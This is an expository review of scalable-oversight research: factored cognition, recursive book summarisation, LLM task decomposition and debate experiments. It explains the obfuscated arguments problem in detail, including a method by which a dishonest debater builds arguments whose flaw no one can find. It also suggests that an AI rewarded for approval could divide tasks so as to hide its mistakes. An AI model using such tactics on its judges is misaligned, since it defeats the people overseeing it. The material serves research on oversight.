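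True claims failed for different reasons. In 8 of 12 cases that Ought examined, mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially. In others, the evidence was spread too thinly across the review. For example, one review shows its approval of a film through a long, sympathetic description of the heroine's bad day, and no single sentence of it would persuade a judge. Irving and colleagues had predicted this problem for debate. The rule that every step must pass made it worse.

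Factored cognition also predicts that deeper trees can handle harder questions. The experiment did not establish that the longer arguments worked better than the short ones, and some judges of the longer arguments had more text on which to base their decisions. The sample also favored the longer format, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited that format.

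### What the weak results count against

The 2018 sessions are poor evidence against factored cognition because the participants were new to the work and ran out of time on questions they seemed able to solve. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

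Christiano and colleagues had also argued that amplification needs less from teamwork than a company does. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can learn from them, and the next round starts from a better X. The copies can work one after another, and they have no competing interests to manage. By this argument, a team can take two hours over a ten-minute question, as long as its answer is better than one member could give within the same limits. Neither Mosaic nor Relay compared a team's answers with those of one member working within the same limits.

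Christiano and colleagues were encouraged that human organisations often outperform individuals. The comparison is loose, because employees usually know what their project is for, whereas factored cognition depends on participants working without that knowledge.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the 2019 results. By October, more than 60 participants together worked over 150 hours a week. The film-review arguments had only about one to five steps, and judges made mistakes on single steps. A bigger team would not help when the decisive evidence doesn't fit into a short quotation.

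Adding steps might help, because critics could then make and defend their own claims, as Ought proposed. But each added step would also give judges another chance to make a mistake. Suppose judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. They would then accept a sound argument with four steps 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps 12% of the time. Giving each step to several judges reduces these errors only if the judges make different mistakes, and in the film reviews they tended to overlook the same missing evidence.

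The film review results are evidence against one way of dividing the work, in which readers had little training, replies could only be quotations, and the verdict depended on the weakest step. They don't rule out better ways of dividing it, but factored cognition still has no clear success with human teams.

### Why the experiments stopped

Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, just before it published the film-review results with a list of improvements for the next round. By October 2020 it had turned to Elicit, then a tool for forecasters.

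In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, staff at Ought said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. They had not known whether to divide up reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Their findings seemed to depend heavily on the task and seemed unlikely to hold in real use. A product with users gave them a basis for deciding which tasks mattered.

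Ought's staff continued to pursue factored cognition, and Ought described Elicit, by then a research assistant for reading scientific papers, as an implementation of it. For example, to decide whether a study was double-blind, such a system could use language models to answer separately whether the participants knew who had received the placebo and whether the researchers knew, and then which paragraphs mention a placebo.

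## Task decomposition with language models

A language model can answer thousands of small questions much faster than Ought's human teams could, which made it practical to try decomposition on a text as long as a novel.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to summarise whole books. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program therefore divided the work:

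1. The program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 per book.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many of the preceding summaries as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The model summarises those summaries in turn, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the book.

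Hired labellers supervised individual steps. They wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the researchers used these choices for reinforcement learning. Above the lowest level of the tree, a labeller read only the summaries from the level below. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than fifty times as long as a single step took.

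For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently to be in GPT-3's training data. Each labeller wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

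### What local checking misses

Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from step to step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

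The labellers had instructions to compare each summary only with the text the model had received. One level up, that text includes the false proposal. A labeller there could not know that it never happened, and might even mark down a summary for leaving out such an important event. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but the models could not read enough text at once. Even under that rule, labellers would probably not have checked the proposal, because it is plausible in a Jane Austen novel.

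A summary can also fail without containing anything false. Resentment between two characters may build up through details too small to mention in any chapter summary, and a clue in a mystery looks trivial until the ending. Each step can then be done correctly while the final summary leaves out the book's theme. Ought had met the same problem in its film reviews, but its judges' lack of training could explain it. OpenAI's labellers were trained and closely supervised, which makes it more likely that dividing the text causes the problem.

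Telling the model what to look for at each step helps somewhat. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to each step and asked the model for an answer or any relevant information. The final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model had to process the whole book again for each question, and someone had to know the question in advance.

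Training on the upper levels of the summary tree brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and one summary that joined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on all levels. The last model trained on all levels was worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. One possible cause is that labellers agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries. If so, human feedback gets noisier at the higher levels, where amplification most depends on it.

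### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *s* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake. The whole task then succeeds with probability

$$p^s$$

If each step is 95% accurate, all 20 steps of a task succeed about 36% of the time. Getting all 20 right 95% of the time requires about 99.7% accuracy per step. This calculation fits arithmetic well but is too pessimistic for a book summary, which can still be good with a few mistakes.

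EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model either gave the answer at once or rewrote the expression one operation at a time, writing (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, and finally −30.

| Depth of nesting | Correct, answering at once | Correct, step by step | Malformed step-by-step responses |
|---|---|---|---|
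| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 46.25% |

Extra computation does not explain the gain. EleutherAI padded the direct version with blanks to give the model as much processing as in the step-by-step version, and the model did slightly worse than without the blanks.

Accuracy fell faster than simple compounding predicts. If each level of nesting had carried the same risk of error as the first, the model would have scored 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too hard. The model had to copy out a longer expression each time, and it often lost track of the brackets.

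In another test, closer to amplification, EleutherAI defined functions in terms of earlier functions. GPT-3 worked out which values it needed, found them through separate queries and combined the results. This raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0% at depth 1, but only from 0.6% to 5.7% at depth 2 and from zero to 0.9% at depth 3. On word problems with five answer options, GPT-3 scored about 22% even after seeing worked solutions, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Those solutions left out much of the reasoning that leads from the words to the calculation, so they didn't break the hardest part of the problem into steps.

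Better models make fewer mistakes per step, and voting can remove many of the rest. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The program discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

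If a wrong answer always competes with the right one and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of completing *s* steps is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With 95% accuracy per call and a lead of three votes, 20 steps now succeed about 99.7% of the time instead of 36%.

The formula assumes that the calls make mistakes independently. This was nearly true in the puzzle, where two runs over 10,000 sampled steps never made an error on the same step. It would not be true of the *Pride and Prejudice* passage, because most copies of a model that see only that passage will probably infer a marriage proposal. If all the errors were shared in this way, voting would leave the chance of success at 36%. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, so their result is about carrying out a plan reliably, and many hard questions come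 without one.

### Finding the step that fails

A developer who can see the intermediate answers can look for a step that keeps failing and change it. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought did this for Elicit. Ought began with a simple division of the task, ran it on scientific papers for which it had the correct answers, traced each failure to a step, then revised that step and tried again.

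Elicit originally answered a question about a paper by choosing the most relevant paragraph and answering from that paragraph alone. When asked whether clinical trials had used a placebo, it was wrong about 14 of 48, each time because it had chosen the wrong paragraph. The new version answered the question from each paragraph separately, then combined the answers.

Two other tasks were to report how closely patients had followed a treatment and to answer questions about papers on language processing. For both, the researchers kept the paragraphs for which the model assigned the lowest probability to the reply "the answer is not mentioned", then added examples of good answers to the prompt.

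| Task | Test items | Original method | Better use of paragraphs | With example answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% | – |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% | – |
| Adherence to treatment | 135 | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 55% | 69% |

On the last two tasks, about half of the improvement came from examples rather than splitting. The placebo result is also less impressive than it looks, since a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, although it could describe the placebo only 10% of the time. Reppert and colleagues had also built a branch that followed their own way of reading, which was to list the groups in the trial, describe each one and see whether any received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing. The program improved mainly because it searched the paper more thoroughly.

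Seeing the steps let the developers find out why an answer was wrong. But they always knew the correct answer already, and scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Performance and supervision since 2025

More recent systems let the model decide how to split a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and pass pieces to other model calls, which can divide them further. One test requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. The answer, also a list, is scored from 0 to 100 for completeness and accuracy. GPT-5 scored 0.1 alone, 58.0 with one level of calls to a smaller model and 76.0 with three levels.

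Much of the gain came from the programming environment, since GPT-5 scored 43.9 with it even without calls to other models. Extra levels of calls did not always help. On questions about large collections of program code, accuracy was 58% without further calls, 66% with two levels and 58% with three.

*Recursive Language Models* and *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) are both about performance, and no person judges the pieces in either. In the second, a model hands parts of a problem to fresh copies of itself. Each copy returns only its answer and discards its working, which keeps the main model's context short. The paper proves that this lets a model with a limited context solve problems that would otherwise need an exponentially longer context. But a supervisor may want to read the discarded working, so a system built for oversight would have to keep it.

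To help with supervision, decomposition has to produce subtasks that somebody can judge, and those judgements have to combine into a sound judgement of the whole task. Shah and colleagues describe the aim as breaking any question that is too hard to supervise into questions that people can presumably supervise. Anthropic's *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* comes closer to this aim than the recursive systems do. When its models answered subquestions in separate contexts, their stated reasoning reflected their actual reasoning more faithfully than when they reasoned in one continuous text. Their accuracy only sometimes approached that of continuous reasoning, so improving supervision this way could reduce performance.

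Who divides the task also matters for supervision. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that human designers can build in fixed checks, such as a step that screens for unsafe output, but that a fixed division can't adapt to each problem. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a strong AI system to divide tasks into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. The judge would depend on the strong system to choose the right parts. Even though nobody designed the fixed division in Wu and colleagues' work to hide anything, it caused their book summaries to lose important information. A system rewarded for getting its work approved might learn to divide tasks in ways that hide its mistakes.

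Some tasks may not divide well. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps such tasks whole and uses experts in different fields, who can rule out wrong answers even if none of them can confirm the right one. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still listed as open the questions of which tasks can usefully be divided and how to keep the division useful for oversight.

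### How much of the loop has run

Wu and colleagues carried out part of the 2018 training loop. They used the model's summaries to help people judge longer stretches of a book, trained the model on those judgements and repeated the process. They called this a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. But they left out the step in which a model learns to give the combined answer directly, here by going straight from a book to its summary. That step would have required a model that could read a whole book, and it would have saved little computation, because summarizing the passages took most of it. Book length is less of an obstacle now, since GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, enough for a novel of 100,000 words.

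Reppert and colleagues also left this kind of training to future work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 records of a much larger model dividing up long texts, which raised the small model's scores by a median of 28%. This resembles the part of the 2018 algorithm in which a second model learned to imitate how the expert split questions, except that the larger model takes the expert's place. The small model became better at managing the division of a text, but it still had to divide the text to reach an answer.

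Unless the model is trained on the combined answers, it must keep working through the whole tree of subtasks. To compare ten novels, Wu and colleagues' method would need more than 2,000 calls to the model just to summarize them, and the mistakes in all ten summaries would carry over into the comparison.

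## Human debates and the obfuscated arguments problem

While Ought was testing whether people can divide up hard questions, a team at OpenAI led by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran the debates between people that Irving and Askell had called for. In 2019 and 2020, whenever the researchers found a fault in the debates, they changed the rules to fix it, until they found a fault that they couldn't think of a rule to fix.

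### Physics questions and lay judges

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules that would let a layperson reward a physicist for being right rather than for sounding right. They expected that rules that failed with human experts would also be hard to rely on with machines.

Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judge did not. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Nobody hid anything from the judge, so the gap was in capability rather than information. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge saw only in short quotations, but preferred physics because the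 judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

Good questions were hard to find. Each had to be one that careful judges often got wrong, that the debaters were sure they could answer correctly, and that no single argument could settle. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why it behaves that way.

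At first the team planned a statistical study. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team meant to compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and with their accuracy after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is close to consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023.

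The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on one. Barnes and colleagues concluded that honesty needed a systematic advantage, not just a small statistical edge. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. From then on they mostly debated among themselves, looking for ways the liar could win and changing the rules to prevent them. Barnes told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

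### How liars escaped, and the rules that answered them

In free-form debates, the liar could avoid the point. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The liar pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

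The team responded by making the debate narrow down to one small claim:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each adds objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a limit on rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

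To keep the test severe, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Having the debaters write at the same time addressed another flaw. Liars often divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked this case than when they also presented their own, so the rules had both debaters do both. A later rule let debaters challenge whether their opponent's claims, taken together, supported the opponent's answer, so an honest debater could attack a misleading implication without having to find a false claim.

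Narrow claims made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is none. The dishonest debater could wait to see which step was attacked and then choose the meaning that protected it. With 250 characters, the honest debater had little room to explain the double meaning.

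Cross-examination addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know which step later came under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks. If the copy gives different answers when asked again, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

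People can't be copied, so the human debaters imitated this rule by backtracking. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the original statement, fixed its meaning, and continued from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept sending the debate back. The team also designed a version with two people on each side, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

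A dishonest debater could also force a draw by looping. If chance decided which debater chose the next topic, the liar could return to the same question whenever their turn came. In *Debate update*, published in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that deducts a small part of a debater's score each time they choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is will make up the loss by winning, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing score because there is no mistake to find.

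Uncertain claims needed a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. The liar comes out ahead whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time, so rewarding wins would teach overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. The liar's average advantage is then

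$$0.98\log_2\frac{0.9999}{0.98}+0.02\log_2\frac{0.0001}{0.02}\approx-0.12$$

The liar gains a little most of the time but loses heavily on the other 2%, and so does worse overall.

The remaining changes were more practical. Debaters argued over which answer was better rather than which claim was true, because some claims, such as "the king of France is bald", are hard to call true or false. A person who knew no more physics than the judge and hadn't seen the debate answered questions about what the puzzle meant. Workers from the recruitment service Positly judged carelessly, so the team required judges to get five out of five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, to select people who would be careful but still need help.

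### An error that neither debater can find

The rules let an honest debater direct the judge to the opponent's mistake, but this only helps if the debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the liar could use Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and should make the water squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step failed. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it.

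Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. It meets the following conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of bad steps, perhaps only one, makes the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search, such as following branches at random, would probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where the bad steps are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

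The honest debater's own argument may also be long and depend on every step, so the liar can claim that it too contains an error somewhere. Another condition is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the liar could point out such an error if it existed. Otherwise the judge could trust the honest argument because nobody had found a mistake in it.

The judge sees two complicated arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error that is hard to locate. Every step in the honest argument is correct, and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one. The judge could reject both, but debate would then be useless for questions whose true answers need long arguments.

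An obfuscated argument differs from a confusing one, in which the honest debater can see the mistake but struggles to explain it. A better judge, clearer language or cross-examination may help with a confusing argument. But an obfuscated argument can be clear at every step, and the dishonest debater can commit to all the steps in advance. Even a judge who can assess any single step correctly can't tell which one to check.

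### Factoring as an example

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The question is whether it has any prime factors.

The honest debater uses a primality test, a calculation that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. The test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, and the debater offers a proof that the test is reliable. The liar chooses some number *X* and makes two claims:

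1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. It has no prime factor larger than *X*.

At least one claim must be false, but the liar chooses *X* so that both seem about equally likely to be true. If the honest debater could always tell which one to attack, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it and choosing the correct half. After roughly 2,000 divisions, only the factor would be left. Reliably refuting the liar is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

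An honest debater who has to guess is unlikely to succeed. If an argument has one error and splits in two each round, the chance of still being on the right branch after *d* rounds is

$$2^{-d}$$

After 20 rounds, the chance that the small interval the judge checks contains a factor is less than one in a million. The judge will therefore almost certainly find that the liar's claim about that interval is true.

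Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring, so the liar's failure to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct. The judge might also learn to distrust arguments that divide an enormous range in two. Barnes and Christiano feared arguments that look more like ordinary reasoning, and pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted faulty proofs for years.

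### How to build one on purpose

The example works because the liar doesn't need to know where the mistake is. In logic, anyone can build an argument like this for a false claim *F* by taking an unrelated claim *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserting both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true.

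The liar then defends each assertion in the same way. To support an assertion *A*, the liar picks another uncertain claim *B* and asserts "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". If *A* is true, both are true. If *A* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. Doing the same for the other assertion gives the liar four assertions, one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of assertions and halves the chance of picking the false one.

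For ordinary questions, Barnes and Christiano suggested that the liar choose a relevant claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends that claim with others chosen the same way. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

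Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easier way to find the flaw than to inspect every step. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they had worked out less than halfway already had around 30 steps each. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

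An expert may be confident for reasons that have little to do with any argument a layperson can check. For example, a physicist may have learned from experience that a problem is simpler to treat in terms of energy than forces. Barnes told Filan that this sort of experience could make her suspicious of an approach to mechanics, but that she would have no such intuition about quantum physics. Even an expert who has the intuition can't prove it to the judge without going through the many problems it came from.

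Random checking works on an argument that is still valid after a few mistakes. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails only if at least 100 are wrong. Checking 22 steps at random will find a mistake in a failed argument about 90% of the time. If a single wrong step is enough to make the argument fail, the same number of checks will find it only about 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only with arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive some errors, unless researchers could identify other arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that small or robust.

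### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can still fail if a question is split into parts that the model can't solve. Suppose a person asks whether a large number has a factor and divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals. The model answers "no" for each interval. If only one interval contains a factor, 999 of the answers are right, but the combined answer is wrong. Someone who checks a few of the answers probably won't find the error.

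A reply to a reader in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post similarly explained that judges can't always tell a bad decomposition with a wrong answer from a good one with a right answer without unpacking the whole tree, which amplification is meant to avoid. If the mistake went unnoticed, the model would also learn the wrong answer and use it in later rounds.

A reader with the whole text could have found the errors in Ought's film reviews and OpenAI's book summaries. But nobody involved can identify the false part of an obfuscated decomposition, even with access to everything the model has seen.

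### How strong the evidence was

Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that liars can do this in general. The team had devised some such arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce more. Barnes and Christiano did not report how many debates were won this way. No one had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

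*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these debates and suggests that AI debaters may tend towards it. The debate about the pipes supports this account, since Barnes had not set out to construct a puzzle whose flaw could not be found. Barnes and Christiano also gave examples from free-form debates, but there the liar had easier tactics, such as evasion, and it was less clear that obfuscation helped.

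The evidence for the obfuscated arguments problem is thin, but it is harder to blame on human weakness than Ought's failures, in which judges overlooked things that a better judge might have noticed. The factoring argument applies to any debater with limited computing power, and a more capable debater may be able to build larger arguments as well as search them. It is unclear how often a liar can find an obfuscated argument for a realistic question, and whether the honest debater can usually avoid the problem by arguing differently.

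Barnes returned to this problem in 2025, in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which presents a protocol meant to stop liars from winning with obfuscated arguments. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether the problem is serious. The protocol handles her original examples by discounting any argument, even an honest one, that depends too delicately on its parts. She thought it plausible that her method for constructing obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

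Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, replied that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes recommended using well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and counting a method as successful only if judges reach the correct answer very reliably. Studies that aim to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so each debate gets few resources and is shallow. Irving agreed that the high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some later ones.

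By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% takes roughly 900 debates in each group. Far fewer are enough to show that a format is unreliable. If judges using it are right only 70% of the time, they have less than a 4% chance of getting 18 or more out of 20 debates right. With only 20 debates, judges have time to study each one, and researchers have time to trace every failure to its cause, which a search for obfuscated arguments requires.

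Jacob Pfau, who also took part in the exchange, proposed asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof and the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so checking the steps would not settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

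### Looking for obfuscation between language models

Few experiments have tested true obfuscation in debates between language models. Some researchers also use the word "obfuscation" for several similar failures.

Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to advisers "obfuscating" the relevant evidence. In these cases, the adviser withheld from the judge a passage of the story that an opponent who had read it could have quoted. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater missed an argument or piece of evidence that a more careful debater would have found. Neither result shows an error that both debaters were unable to locate.

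An opponent who has the text can also easily locate a fabricated quotation. The judge may not know whom to believe, but the experimenters can fix this by marking genuine quotations, as Michael and colleagues did. A long-winded argument may exhaust the judge even though the opponent knows exactly which sentence is false. A length limit or a more patient judge would help in that case.

Errors by the judge can produce the same low accuracy. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges corrected their mistaken beliefs through debate, while weaker AI judges did not. The debates covered unfamiliar science such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. If the honest side had been unable to answer the false claims, the human judges should have struggled too, so the AI judges probably failed because they judged poorly.

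Many debates between models may be too short for obfuscation to matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debates about code and logic and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For one group of model pairings, removing the rebuttals barely changed how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. An obfuscated argument depends on many rounds of subdivision, which such debates barely use.

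Shah and colleagues describe two obstacles to testing debate that probably apply here too. A weak model used as the judge may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The task also has to be too complex for ordinary human feedback, yet simple enough for current debaters to make some progress on it. A test for obfuscation would also need to check, outside the debate, whether the honest model can find the false step when it has time to search. If it can, and the judge still sides with the dishonest model, the cause isn't obfuscation.

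Software may provide natural examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to say where, and the programmer may not know either. They give this only as an illustration and report no debates about such code. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* still described obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle in the theory of debate, and it cited Barnes's 2020 work for the problem.

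## Theorems about debate and attempts to test them

Obfuscated arguments matter to the theory of debate because its first theorem assumes that an honest debater can always find the opponent's mistake. Later theorems weaken this assumption or account for resources that the first one left out.

### What optimal debate can decide

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by the resources it takes to answer them. The class P contains questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a number is prime. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains questions for which a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For example, it may be very hard to tell whether a large number has a factor between 1 and a million billion, but anyone given the factor can check it with one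 division. PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to ways of supervising an AI system. A polynomial-time judge who answers questions directly can handle P. If one agent supplies evidence and the judge checks it, they can handle NP. With a second agent, the judge can settle questions of the form "can Alice say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies?" Each further turn adds another "can Alice" or "whatever Bob", so the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

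$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here *H* is the judge's program, ∃ ("there is") marks Alice's turns, and ∀ ("for every") marks Bob's. The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer in a polynomial number of turns. The proof is two sentences long because a textbook result already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

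### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below a large number. For example, if Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), she has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The two parts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that one in turn.

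| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 7, 3 from 8 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 11, 2 from 12 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 13, 1 from 14 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is |

After four halvings, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could have called 14 prime instead, or hidden the extra prime in a lower half, but she would still have to defend a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number for primality. For all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 halvings, while checking every number would take about 10³⁰ tests. The same method works for a long simulation without randomness. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue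 until they disagree about a single step.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes very roughly 10¹⁵ steps, and if Bob can't do the calculation, he can only guess. The theorem avoids this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They inferred that, in principle, a debate system would be limited by its own ability and training rather than the judge's.

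### Limiting the debaters' computing power

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which assumes that both debaters have limited computing power and the judge has even less. They proved that an honest debater can then always win without solving an intractable problem. This prevents a dishonest debater from winning with obfuscated arguments, but the proof covers fewer problems, and the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge.

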